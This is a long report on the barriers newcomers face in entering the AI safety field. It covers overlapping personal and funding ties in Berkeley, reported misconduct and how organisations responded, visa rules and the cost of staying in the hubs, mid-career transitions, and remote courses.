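Rob Bensinger also thinks the norms he lists in *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* suit multicultural groups. They include defining your terms, distinguishing what someone said from what they seem to mean, and treating others as peers. A critic replied that rationalists often do badly with outsiders, who will be confused or put off by phrases like "my model of you says you believe X". Bensinger answered that strange jargon wasn't one of the norms. That is true, but newcomers also have to deal with the people who follow the norms.

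Another reader of the Berkeley vignettes blamed many of the area's misunderstandings on its mix of people. They come from all over the world, and many are socially awkward. Some try to be very explicit, while others grew up thinking that explicitness was very rude, and both can end up wondering whether a colleague hates them.

Researchers often recommend more socialising as a remedy. The University Record suggests that employers create informal places for staff to relax together and give them plenty of chances to get to know each other away from the office. This makes sense for a company that can include everyone. In AI safety, it could also increase the advantage of people who already get invited to social events.

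Written norms help most when the consequences are also clear. LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post or comment, and apply particularly high standards to newcomers who write about AI. They promise feedback on rejected submissions, which they display on a public page without usernames so that others can check their decisions. The engineer might find a rejection discouraging, but she would know about it and have some idea why it happened. If she asked a bad question at a dinner in Berkeley, she might never hear from the researcher again.

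## What happens when friends, partners, funders and employers are the same people?

The engineer in Warsaw might eventually rent a room from one AI safety researcher, get a desk through another and apply for a grant from someone who is dating one of them. When relationships overlap like this, money and jobs can go to the wrong people, and people can risk a lot by complaining about a colleague or leaving.

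### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-documented case is a three-year, $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made to OpenAI in March 2017. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. On the grant's public page, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

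The disclosure is two sentences near the end of the page, which doesn't mention anyone stepping aside from the decision. Open Philanthropy had judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria, largely because of its technical advisers' views. At least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, though the page doesn't name the ones whose views counted. Open Philanthropy also talked to other AI labs and safety organisations before deciding.

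Open Philanthropy presented the informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage, because they would help the organisations communicate. This is reasonable, since the grant was mainly meant to win influence over how OpenAI handled safety, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, which is easier among people who already trust each other. But it is also harder to refuse or stop funding people you live with.

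Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and that looks right today. There is no way to know now, but a panel with no personal ties to OpenAI might well have funded it too, and might also have demanded more in return.

The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Karnofsky later joined the company. A single household from 2017 therefore connects the field's largest funder with two of the leading AI companies.

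Open Philanthropy changed its policy on relationship disclosures in August 2017, according to a list kept by Naik, who has followed the funder for years. Disclosure helps outsiders decide how far to trust a decision, but making the decision fairer requires recusal, which means that the person with the conflict of interest takes no part in it.

### Recusal in a small field

In 2025, Transformer reported similar ties around the evaluation group METR. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. By 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR had also hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours.

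None of this shows that anyone made a biased decision, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith. But outsiders can't easily check this, so they may doubt METR's test results even when the results are right.

The attacks on effective altruism in autumn 2026 made those doubts more political. AFP reported that Dario Amodei denied any link to the movement. That may accurately describe his views today, but in 2017 he was advising the movement's largest funder and living with that funder's director, so journalists will keep asking about the link.

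*Power dynamics between people in EA* (Wise, 2022) gives an example of recusal. Julia Wise, a community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) whose job included helping with personal conflicts, advised two people who were considering a relationship. One worked at a main funder of the area where the other, who was more junior, hoped to work. The funder's policy was that its employee would leave any decision about the partner to colleagues. Wise also offered to help the junior person find other funders, in case applying there felt too awkward.

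Asking people with a conflict of interest to step aside works well in a large organisation. But suppose a funder has only four people who understand AI safety well enough to judge a proposal. One is the applicant's partner, another is her housemate and a third used to work for her. If all three step aside, one person decides alone. If only the partner steps aside, the housemate and the former employee are two of the three people left to decide.

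A rule about spouses would also miss some relationships. In polyamorous relationships, people have more than one partner with everyone's consent, and some effective altruists have said they aren't comfortable applying to their partner's partner for money.

### Small differences in power

Wise wrote mostly about differences in power that are too slight for a formal policy to cover. Someone may have influence because grantmakers listen to them, because they can get people into an office or a party, or because a younger person looked up to them years ago. When such a person asks for a favour, the other person may feel obliged to agree, even though the one asking sees it as a request between equals.

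At meals and parties too, junior people are often right to think that a senior person is assessing them as a future employee or grantee, so "every lunch feels a bit like a job interview". Others don't realise they are being assessed and make a bad impression without knowing it. One reader who had just started working full-time on an effective altruism project was jarred to find that more than half the guests at some social events were people they dealt with professionally.

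Dating a senior person can unfairly help a junior one, but Wise points out that it can also unfairly hurt them. The senior partner may be so anxious to avoid favouritism that they treat the junior one unfairly. The junior partner may not apply for jobs or grants where the other has influence, and colleagues may put their successes down to the relationship. Two people can also start as equals and find later that one manages the other. Wise knew two people who had decided against a casual fling and were relieved when one of them later became the other's manager.

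Wise based all this on her work and her own experience, not on a survey, but other testimony supports it. In 2023, a woman who had spent seven years in a heavily male part of effective altruism wrote that, for a while, every senior researcher she approached for mentorship seemed to try to date her instead, then avoided her when she said no. Most of them were respectful, so she had no single incident to report, but she said the pattern had seriously damaged her career.

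She later moved to the Bay Area for a PhD. A couple of people there controlled access to shared offices, networking events and extra funding that she needed. As far as she knew, they were all men, and at least one had shown romantic interest in her. She kept quiet because her field had so few women that she could not have stayed anonymous. A conflict-of-interest policy would probably not have helped her, since each man was free to decide whom to mentor.

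Leaving is hard for similar reasons. Suppose the engineer lives in a Berkeley group house and works at a desk that a housemate found for her. If she accuses the housemate's best friend of harassment, she may need a new home, a new office and new references in the same month. At an ordinary software company in Warsaw, she would mainly risk her job. The reader who was jarred by the parties recommended keeping friends outside the movement, saving enough to quit and learning skills that other employers want. This is good advice, but someone who has just moved to Berkeley is unlikely to have local friends outside the field.

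### What women told TIME

In February 2023, TIME reported that seven women connected to effective altruism had described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents and other people's memories, including those of people the women had told soon afterwards. Many of the women asked for anonymity because so few people control the best jobs.

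Much of the alleged abuse happened in the Bay Area, and the rest in three other states and abroad. TIME doesn't report how many of the women worked on AI, but two of the cases clearly involve AI researchers.

A woman who was starting a career in AI research in 2018 met a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. She said he argued over a meal in New York for the benefits of sexual relationships between older men and very young women, and she felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed that she had talked about it. Another woman, who had dated the same man some years earlier, accused him of attempting a sexual act while she was asleep.

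The second case concerns a San Francisco house where AI researchers, start-up founders and effective altruists lived together. A former girlfriend of the man who helped run it accused him of sexual misconduct. The woman who ran it with him said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both allegations and said his co-leader was using them to keep control of the house. Both women said they had gone to the police, who confirmed that two reports existed but wouldn't describe any action they had taken.

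The residents had brought in a mediator whom people in the community already used for such disputes. According to the co-leader, the mediator told them never to go to the police and said the worst possible outcome would be ruining the man's career. The mediator replied that this misrepresented her. She said she believed the women and often advises against involving the police because it can be retraumatising. The man eventually gave up his role.

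In an office, a manager could have made this decision instead of the people who had to live with the result. One of the women in the TIME article later argued that so many of the cases came from the Bay Area because people there network professionally in shared houses, which have no HR department. She also said that an AI community in Silicon Valley retaliated against her after she reported harm. Another woman said in the article that after she made an accusation, her friends cut her off in texts so alike that they seemed to follow a template.

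The following month, Bloomberg News reported allegations of abuse in rationalist communities, which are closer to AI safety in Berkeley than most of effective altruism is.

### How organisations responded

Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She questioned whether the movement was to blame, since sexual misconduct happens throughout society. CEA's community health team later said it had already acted on some of the cases in the article, for instance by banning the accused from its events. It said it had offered help in other cases but got no answer, and that it hadn't known about some of them.

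Wise (2025) records in *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA* that one of the men in the article then identified himself. He was on the board of the charity that housed CEA. Wise had heard about the incident in 2021, when he was already a board member. She was responsible for dealing with the complaint, so she had to judge a friend who helped govern her employer. She acknowledged making mistakes, the charity brought in outside investigators, and he resigned.

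In 2023, Catherine Low of CEA announced an inquiry in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, which also covered non-binary and trans people. Many commenters also asked whether CEA was more lenient with people whose work it considered important. CEA answered that if it had good reason to think someone had committed a serious offence such as assault, it would not want them at its events, however valuable their work. It said it had made about five exceptions in seven years, either because the victim didn't want action or because the assault was long ago and there was strong reason to think the person was no longer a risk.

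When the behaviour was minor or the rumours were unconfirmed, CEA's team might advise against an applicant if a grantmaker or admissions team was already unsure about them. If the grantmaker saw a lot of value in the person, CEA would try to reduce the risk instead, for example by talking to them about their behaviour. It generally didn't try to block research funding over someone's conduct in person.

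This policy is understandable, since a total ban for one clumsy flirtation would be harsh. But under it, a promising researcher can get away with more than an average one, and an average one can lose a grant because of a rumour and never know why. Either would count as informal gatekeeping.

A later case at CEA in the UK, unrelated to AI safety, shows that formal procedures can fail too. In November 2024, an employee wrote a long document of workplace complaints that included an account of a female colleague's rape, which had happened outside work. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 staff eventually had access to the document. The woman learned about it only because one of them told her informally, and she says senior managers did nothing for nine months.

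After she complained, external lawyers found in October 2025 that the document was harassment. CEA still planned to invite both employees to the same events, and she resigned. She appealed, and a second investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The employee who wrote the document then left CEA. The chief executive apologised and said that staff had focused on the complaints in the document and failed to act on the rest.

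She at least had an employer with legal duties and a board to appeal to. A woman harassed by a grantmaker at a house party may have neither.

### Is it worse than elsewhere?

A forum essay in May 2026 argued that there was no good evidence that effective altruism has an unusual amount of sexual harassment. The Centre for Effective Altruism handled 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021, and the essay counted three to six of them as clear sexual misconduct. In a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, that is 0.03–0.13% a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT receive reports at a rate of about 0.6–2% a year.

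This comparison is very weak. Students know that their university has an office for such reports, whereas many newcomers to effective altruism have never heard of CEA's team. The definitions also differ. And a community where people are afraid to complain will look safer than it is. A survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex avoids some of these problems because it asked people directly. Of the women who identified as effective altruists, 18% said they had experienced sexual harassment at work at some point, compared with 20% of other women. But women who had left the movement because of harassment would mostly be counted among the other women.

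Women who replied to the essay disagreed with each other. One said that people had flirted with her inappropriately at more than half of the ten or so effective altruism conferences she had attended, but at none of about 20 other professional conferences. She hadn't reported any of it, partly because the mixture of social and professional life left her unsure what the rules were. She thought things had improved. Another guessed that effective altruism was better than average. A third, who works in Washington, said that groping by tipsy older men was normal at work events there, and that when something similar happened at an AI policy event, the organisers were much more helpful than she would have expected in industry.

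The share of men matters even if they behave no worse than men elsewhere. If 1% of men harass women, a community of 500 men and 500 women would have one harasser for every 100 women, while a community of 690 men and 310 women would have more than two.

That is roughly the balance in effective altruism. Wise reports that about 69% of respondents to the movement's survey are men, down from 75% in its early years, and that people who joined in 2024 were more evenly split. Technical AI safety is probably more male, since it recruits heavily from computer science.

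CEA's inquiry should have helped to answer these questions. It drew on existing data and about 40 interviews with women and non-binary people. CEA shared the results with many organisations, office managers and group organisers in 2023, but has not published them, for what a member of the team described as bureaucratic reasons. Some of the criticism is harsh, such as the forum post *Effective Altruism (and the adjacent communities) has a Sexism problem*, and it can't be answered with unpublished findings.

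Between 2016 and 2018, London's effective altruism group found that women were as likely as men to come to one event but less likely to return. Women went to talks and reading groups about as often as men, but much less often to socials and strategy meetings. If people hear about jobs at socials, fewer women will hear about them. The group guessed people's gender from their names and appearance, and its work covered every effective altruism cause, so the pattern may not hold for AI safety today.

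### What is peculiar to AI safety?

Other professions also have many couples and grudges. Academics pair up so often, Transformer points out, that the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university has a name, the "two-body problem". Someone from medicine told Wise that doctors have equally complicated relationships at every level of seniority, and recommended finding a partner who knows nothing about your work.

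AI safety differs from other fields mainly in how few independent people a newcomer can turn to. A biologist who falls out with a professor can apply to hundreds of other universities, and public research funders usually bar reviewers from judging applications from relatives and close collaborators. A safety researcher who falls out with one Berkeley household may meet its members again at the next employer, or at the foundation that funds it. Some academic subfields are just as small, and doctoral students can depend even more on a single supervisor, though they rarely live with that supervisor.

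The belief that the work is important may add to the pressure. Universities sometimes protect star professors to keep grants and prestige. People who think a researcher might help prevent human extinction have a stronger reason to protect him, and his accuser may have the same reason. Several women told TIME that the movement's lofty goals let members see themselves as good people no matter how they treated those around them.

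The engineer would be less exposed at London's AI Security Institute, because the government would pay her salary and she could live with people who don't know her colleagues. In Berkeley, she could get some of the same protection by renting from someone outside the field, though she might miss a few dinners.

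## How do people from other countries and careers experience the hubs?

The engineer in Warsaw can reach the hubs more easily than most people outside them. As a Polish citizen, she can usually visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa, and London is less than three hours away by air. An equally good engineer in Addis Ababa would have to put down at least $10,000 to apply for an American visitor visa. Three months in Berkeley could cost someone on an average Indian salary more than two years' pay. Unfamiliar manners also put some people off, but the evidence that immigration rules and money keep people away is much stronger.

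### Who is already in the community

There seems to be no published survey of AI safety staff by nationality. The closest substitute is the effective altruism survey, which 2,078 people answered in 2024. It covers people working on every cause, and nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement.

Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that 34% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the UK, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. London had the most respondents of any city (6.7%), followed by the Bay Area (5.7%). Only about 7% of respondents, or roughly 145 people, lived in low- and middle-income countries, which have more than 80% of the world's people. About half of those respondents were in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

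About 34% of effective altruists surveyed in the UK came from another country, compared with 12% in the US. This might mean that London is easier for foreigners to reach, but many of them may have come to study or moved from elsewhere in Europe before Brexit.

Three-quarters of respondents identified as white in 2024, down from 83% in 2018, and about 10% identified as Asian. White and non-white respondents were about equally satisfied with the community, averaging 7.1 and 7.2 out of 10. Non-white respondents were less likely to say that contact with effective altruism had harmed their mental health (11% compared with 16%). These results are mildly encouraging, but people who felt unwelcome and left are unlikely to have answered. Ethnicity is also a poor guide to nationality, since a British Asian who grew up in London, for example, doesn't need a visa to work there.

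Respondents in the US and UK were slightly less satisfied than those in the rest of Europe. Elsey and Moss think this is partly because the US and UK respondents had been involved for longer, and people who have been involved longer tend to be less satisfied. Only 22% of respondents in the US and 26% in the UK belonged to a local group, compared with 40–80% in many other countries. Membership was particularly low in the Bay Area. Group leaders in small communities may have persuaded most of their members to take the survey, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, a newcomer to the Bay Area probably can't meet most of the community by joining the local group.

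Another survey, from December 2023 and January 2024, looked at why people were unhappy. In *Updates on community health survey results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers sorted written answers from 304 people. Diversity and inclusion came up in 38% of the answers, more than any other subject. But this category combined complaints about gender, age, race and nationality, such as too much focus on the US and UK. It also included a few people who thought the community paid too much attention to diversity. Concerns about elitism, such as a preference for certain universities, were counted separately.

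The survey also recruited some people through a forum post that advertised a survey about harassment, and Moss and colleagues found that people who hadn't come through their own mailing list were more likely to mention diversity. So the 38% shows that many dissatisfied members cared about who was in the community, but not how many were thinking about visas or foreigners.

### What newcomers from abroad report

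*First impressions of the EA AI safety ecosystem* (2026) is by a newcomer in Bangalore with a background in business software and no research credentials. They had been in contact with the field for about three months and had just finished a careers bootcamp run by CEA. They found the field livelier than almost any other professional scene they had met, and compared it to a hip part of town full of busy cafés, where most people could talk about the cafés online but couldn't get into many of them.

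The author thought the community had made real efforts on race and gender but had mostly overlooked geography, class and education. They suspected that people still shared many opportunities in private conversations. A few others on the course independently said similar things. The author asked readers for corrections and was testing a project to introduce outsiders to useful contacts, which suggests they still wanted to join.

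Another Indian newcomer had an easier start. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon* is by a mid-career project manager living in Germany with no background in machine learning. The author found the bootcamp on 80,000 Hours' job board and went to Lyon to find out whether the arguments about AI risk held up among people who took them seriously. Neither newcomer was a researcher, but this one could attend a course in a neighbouring country. Where they lived probably affected their chances more than any habits they had grown up with.

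Even people from rich, English-speaking countries can find Berkeley alarming. In *keltan's Shortform*, keltan describes arriving from Newcastle, Australia, in 2024 or earlier, without ever having met a rationalist in person. Within a day keltan had some culture shock and was getting more and more scared, partly because of warnings from people outside the community. keltan also found it very strange to be in the same town as so many people from LessWrong. One of them had earlier asked on a video call whether keltan realised they didn't have to stay in Australia. Encouragement like this may be enough for an Australian, but it would be less helpful to someone who had been refused a visa.

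Another visitor's account, *Reflections on bay area visit*, describes people in Berkeley as more socially awkward, more tolerant of weirdness and more direct than people elsewhere. An unfamiliar accent or an odd way of making conversation should therefore be less of a problem there. But the visitor also noticed that the community treated some people like the popular kids at school, and that people often made important decisions at lunches and parties. Missing these gatherings may hurt a newcomer more than seeming strange.

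Knowing someone at an organisation helps outsiders gain access to it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visit by someone who had been curious about the organisation since it began in 2021. Mike Winer, a physicist, invited the writer to spend two weeks there. *Insights from a community builder in India* describes the opposite situation, in which people lack such contacts. In 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism planned to pay for more organisers in cities that already had many highly engaged effective altruists. The Indian organiser objected that people need something to engage with before they can become highly engaged.

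Accounts from African and Latin American researchers in the hubs are much harder to find. People who decided not to come rarely write about it either, so the available accounts give too favourable a picture of the hubs.

### Wealth, parties, politics and religion

Displays of wealth bother some visitors. The 2022 newcomers' guide to Berkeley warned that it could be a shock to find very well-stocked shared offices and many people who valued their time highly and paid to save it. One visitor, who had been to the Bay Area once, was struck by the materialism and individualism of its effective altruists. When the visitor tried to object publicly, a group of them rebuffed the criticism. The visitor also thought it unfair that people treated the Bay Area as typical of the movement, when nobody would do the same with Berlin.

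One commenter blamed the region more than the movement, arguing that the technology industry draws young men who will move for high pay and that the wider Bay Area is unusually relaxed about casual sex and unconventional relationships. If so, newcomers who felt out of place at an AI safety party might have felt the same at other tech parties in the area. There is almost no testimony about alcohol, and not much from newcomers who avoided events because of polyamory. But people who stopped going to parties for either reason could lose useful contacts without anyone noticing why.

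In the 2024 survey, 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right. The survey didn't cover religion, but in earlier rounds a large majority of respondents had none. These results don't show that people treat conservatives or believers badly. One person whose views often differed from everyone else's in the room came to realise that feeling uncomfortable didn't mean being unwelcome. A Muslim or evangelical newcomer might reasonably want to hear this from someone who shares their faith, but finding that person could take some time.

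Guests who avoid meat for religious reasons can usually eat at community dinners, since nearly half of the respondents were vegetarian or vegan. Elsey and Moss note that most writing on effective altruism has been in English, which may help explain why the movement grew earlier in English-speaking countries.

### Getting into the United States

The advice to spend a summer in Berkeley and meet people is only useful to newcomers who can enter the United States. Someone with no job or fellowship there would normally need a visitor visa (B-1 or B-2), unless their nationality exempts them. The American government has made these visas much more expensive for citizens of 50 countries.

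*US to make visa bond requirements permanent, affecting mostly African countries* (Lee, 2026) explains that applicants put down a bond before their visa interview and get it back if the government refuses the visa, or if they receive one and obey its terms. In August 2026 the State Department made the scheme permanent, raised the maximum bond to $20,000 and removed the lowest option, $5,000. The countries covered include Nigeria, Ethiopia, Senegal and Zambia, according to *Trump Administration Expands Visa Bond Program* (2026).

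Lee reports that nearly half of the roughly 20,000 applicants who had to post a bond in the first year chose not to. Visitor visas issued to citizens of the listed countries fell by 83%. Other restrictions on some of these countries probably explain part of the fall, and most of the applicants had nothing to do with AI. But the bond would also stop a researcher who couldn't find $10,000.

The bonds do not apply to the J visas common in exchange programmes, or to H and O visas for workers, according to Columbia University's *B-1/B-2 Visa Bonds* (2026). So an Ethiopian who has a sponsor for an exchange visit pays no bond, but one who comes to look for a sponsor does. This makes it even more valuable to know someone before arriving.

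Nationality can keep people out of the Bay Area even if they can afford to move there. The United States fully or partly bars citizens of 39 countries, including Mali, Niger and Laos, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. In August 2026 a judge struck down a separate freeze on permanent visas for 75 countries, but the travel ban remained in force.

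Travellers with money can also shorten their wait for a US visa. THISDAYLIVE's *US Announces Non-refundable $750 Visa Fee to Enable Travellers Skip Queues* (2026) reports a fee for skipping the queue. This could help someone who gets a conference place at the last minute, but only if they can risk losing the $750.

Skilled employees usually need an H-1B visa, and the Trump administration wants employers to pay $100,000 when a worker with one enters the country. It renewed the fee in September 2026 although a court had blocked it (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). The extension runs through September 2027 (Legal 500, 2026, *Business Immigration Monthly*). A separate proposal would charge $103,265 per application (Llanos, 2026, *The Trump Administration Gives H-1B Visa Fee Another Try*).

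Employers planning to hire in 2027 cannot be sure which of these charges the courts will uphold. Anthropic could afford either, but a nonprofit with six staff would probably prefer a candidate who is already in the country, because $100,000 would pay for about ten desks in a shared office for a year.

People with an outstanding record can apply for an O-1 visa instead, but these applications usually include letters from established experts, which are harder to get without connections. An O-1 also doesn't guarantee re-entry. NDTV's *Meta AI scientist relocates to London after US denies re-entry* describes Wang, a researcher who had studied and worked in the United States for years. After he visited family and friends in China, American officials refused him the visa stamp he needed to return. Wang moved from San Francisco to London and looked forward to meeting people there who worked on AI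 and AI safety.

### London as a fallback

*MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing for the MATS fellowship, says that most fellows would work in Berkeley but could go to London if they couldn't get a US visa. This arrangement is sensible because some mentors are already in Britain.

However, people who can't get into the United States may also have trouble getting into Britain. The Royal Society's *Borders of science*, from 2023, found that the UK had one of the highest visa refusal rates among the countries it compared, and that applicants from the Global South were disproportionately likely to be refused. Officials mostly met their target of deciding visitor applications within 15 working days, but applicants also had to wait for appointments and sometimes for security clearance, so they regularly needed several months' notice and some missed conferences and collaborations. London is therefore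 a better fallback for someone like Wang than for a student in Lagos.

Organisations also can't always sponsor visas for their fellows. Manifund's *Visa fee support for Australian researcher to join a fellowship with Anthropic* concerns L, a machine learning researcher with papers at major conferences. Anthropic offered L a place on its safety fellowship in the UK and would pay L's salary. But the fellowship didn't count as employment, so the company couldn't sponsor the visa. L needed $4,000 from another source: $2,150 for the health surcharge that migrants pay, $1,315 for processing, $440 for the application and $95 for an appointment. An Anthropic employee had referred L for the grant. Someone with the same offer but less money or no such contact might have had to turn it down.

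People who want to work independently can have even fewer options. Dragon God writes in *Dragon God's Shortform* that they wanted to spend a year or two on independent research and study, and had really hoped to move to London, but visa rules made this impractical. A software engineering job could have led to sponsorship, but Dragon God doubted they could work full-time and study AI safety as well. The remaining choice was a doctorate at their current university, which meant several more years in the same city. An American or Briton trying independent research would mainly have to worry about money.

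The engineer in Warsaw would also need a visa to work in Britain, since Poles lost the automatic right to work there after Brexit, though she can visit for interviews without one.

### What three months in Berkeley would cost

Visa fees that are small in dollars can be large relative to local wages. *Citizenship privilege harms science* reports that a tourist visa to another country costs people in sub-Saharan Africa an average of $52, or about three weeks' earnings, and people in southern Asia $59, or two weeks' earnings. Western Europeans pay an average of less than $18, which some of them earn in under an hour.

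Rent and flights cost much more. Suppose an office worker in India earns $250 a month, close to the average for salaried employees there, and wants to spend three months in Berkeley without a grant. The rents below are 2022 prices, so they are probably too low, and the other figures are rough estimates.

| Cost over three months | Half of a shared bedroom | Private room |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $3,150 | $5,100 |
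| Food and local transport | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Return flight | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Health insurance | $250 | $250 |
| Visa application | $185 | $185 |
| **Total** | **$6,685** | **$8,635** |

This person would need about 27 months' pay for the cheaper version and about 35 months' pay for the private room, not counting their expenses at home or the three months' wages they would give up. A software engineer in India who earns $1,000 a month would need nearly seven months' pay. The engineer in Warsaw would need a little over two months' pay if she takes home $3,000 a month.

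An Ethiopian would also have to find $10,000 to $20,000 for the bond. It is refundable, but someone who has to borrow the money may pay a lot of interest.

London isn't much cheaper. A room in a shared flat costs roughly £1,000 a month, so three months' rent would be about $4,000, which is between the costs of the two Berkeley options.

Visitors can't cover these costs by taking a job, because visitor visas don't allow it. Most applicants for an American visitor visa also have to convince an official that they will go home. Someone who admits that they hope to find work in Berkeley may well be refused.

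A fellowship makes a stay in a hub far more affordable. MATS offers $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, and one month's stipend equals 20 months of that Indian salary. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship at LISA in London, offered £6,000 to £8,000 in early 2026, plus meals and help with travel and accommodation, according to Harvard University's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow*. For someone from a poor country, these programmes may be the only realistic way to spend time in a hub, whereas an unsuccessful applicant from San Francisco can still go to events at Mox.

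### Changing careers

Newcomers with the passport and savings to move may still find that the field doesn't value their previous work. In 2026, a team interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into AI safety, and seven people who led organisations or helped them hire. Thirteen of the professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, called it the most complicated career change they had made.

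One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another, with ten years' experience in product management, heard that candidates should show agency by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Someone else complained that "there are gates and keys and locks that you don't understand".

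Some employers' accounts support these complaints. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that actually measured familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes candidates had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. Three organisations said they struggled to judge credentials from outside the field. For example, a hospital manager may have excellent references from people whom nobody in AI safety knows.

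Employers also have good reasons for caution. One received 670 applications for a single job. Another found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. This supports giving work trials to more outsiders instead of looking harder at their résumés, though each trial takes staff time.

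The interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article about the same problems, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to come forward. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found a job from those still looking. Seven of the professionals had at some point felt they couldn't keep trying, and five had started building something of their own.

Sometimes people reject a whole profession. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, heard from several people that former government employees don't suit AI work because they are "too rigid and rule-bound". The worker replied that public health staff constantly deal with new problems without enough information or resources. These remarks came up in general conversations and about particular projects, never about a specific job. That makes them hard to challenge,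 because there was no hiring decision the worker could ask an employer to explain. The prejudice is also odd because the field puts so much effort into trying to influence governments.

Other newcomers have been treated very kindly. One senior professional was rejected after an hour's interview, with a clear explanation of which skills were missing. The interviewer then arranged a second call to discuss where the professional might fit better, and made several introductions. The professional called this normal in effective altruism, but a field-builder replied that it happens only in a minority of cases. Lim was also welcomed warmly at FAR.AI's London workshop, though the bar for getting in was higher than Lim had expected.

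People trying to enter the field can lose patience even when others are kind to them. One hardware specialist had spent 5 to 15 hours a week for two years trying to change careers, roughly 500 to 1,500 hours in total, and was still waiting for a good enough offer.

### Age and family

The average effective altruist in the 2024 survey was 32, up from 27 in 2014, and had first got involved at about 27. Someone who arrives at age 50 will therefore be older than most of their interviewers.

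The commenter who complained of ageism said young people in the movement often assume that older newcomers are closed-minded, unable to learn and hard to work with. The 50-year-old who found people receptive had to learn the subject and how younger people and the community communicate. They said this was much like any other change of field.

The two accounts can both be true, since each person may have met different people. The 50-year-old had already found a place in the field, and seems to work for Successif, an organisation that helps mid-career professionals enter it, so this is probably one of the better outcomes. In the 2024 survey, older respondents were less satisfied with the community even after the analysts allowed for other differences, such as how long people had been involved. But the survey had no question about age discrimination.

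Family duties are a separate obstacle, although they often come with age. At least three of the professionals in the 2026 interviews had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Others could afford the change themselves but knew people who couldn't. Three had won grants or paid fellowships, but one person who made the move successfully said outsiders find career grants hard to understand.

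A 24-year-old may see a work test that takes several days in person as a free trip to London, but a parent has to find childcare and a carer has to find a replacement. Someone who comes to Berkeley for a fellowship and then gets a job in London has to move twice. One commenter argued that programmes shouldn't ask people to uproot their social lives a second time unless it is absolutely necessary, because long-term friendships depend on living in the same place. That is a good reason to decline a short fellowship abroad, even if the hub is friendly.

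### Is it culture, or a passport?

Existing surveys can't separate these obstacles well, because they usually record nationality or ethnicity without asking whether respondents were refused a visa or couldn't afford to travel. If few Nigerians work in Berkeley, the reason could be visas, rent, a lack of contacts, discomfort at parties, or that few people in Nigeria have heard of the field.

Visa bonds provide some of the best evidence that borders matter on their own. Visitor visas for the affected countries fell by 83% in about a year, and their citizens' manners can't have changed much in that time. The State Department added countries to the visa bond list on different dates, so CEA could check whether applications from a country to its San Francisco conference fell when the country was added, while those to the London conference did not.

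Comparing people who grew up in the same place would also help. If Indians living in Germany get into AI safety about as often as Germans with similar skills, while equally skilled Indians in India rarely do, then distance, money and visas are probably the main obstacles. If Indians in Germany also get in less often than those Germans, employers should look harder at their own habits. Australians would be a useful contrast, since they live far from the hubs but mostly speak English and have more money than Indians.

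Culture probably matters more after people arrive, when they need invitations, endorsements and a reason to stay. MATS could learn about this from the fellows it sends to London because they couldn't get an American visa. They passed the same selection as the fellows in Berkeley but spent the programme 5,000 miles from Berkeley's lunches and parties. If they find equally good jobs afterwards, people elsewhere may need Berkeley less than they fear.

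## Can remote programmes and regional events replace being there?

The engineer in Warsaw may decide she can't afford three months in a hub or doesn't want to leave her job yet. She can still take a course, do supervised research and meet employers online, and she can get most of the information she needs this way. An endorsement is harder to get from a distance, and so is the knowledge people pick up by working beside experienced researchers.

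### Online courses and hackathons

Most people would probably start with one of BlueDot Impact's free courses. Learners are put in groups of about eight, read for two or three hours a week, and then discuss the reading live for two hours. More than 10,000 people have taken the courses, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. Anyone could read the materials alone, since they are free online, but Ang (2026) writes in *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you?* that people are really applying for access to a community of more than 8,000.

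The best evidence on what students do after a course is old. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers 342 people who were offered places in 2022, of whom 18 already worked on AI safety. By 2024, 123 of the 342 (36%) worked on it more or less full-time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 already wanted to work in the field, so BlueDot doesn't claim that the course caused the whole increase. The other 20 had shown no interest when they applied, and BlueDot thinks most of them would be doing something else without the course.

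At £440 per student, the course cost about £7,500 for each of those 20 people, which would be very cheap. But BlueDot had no comparison group, and some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety anyway, especially because ChatGPT came out that November.

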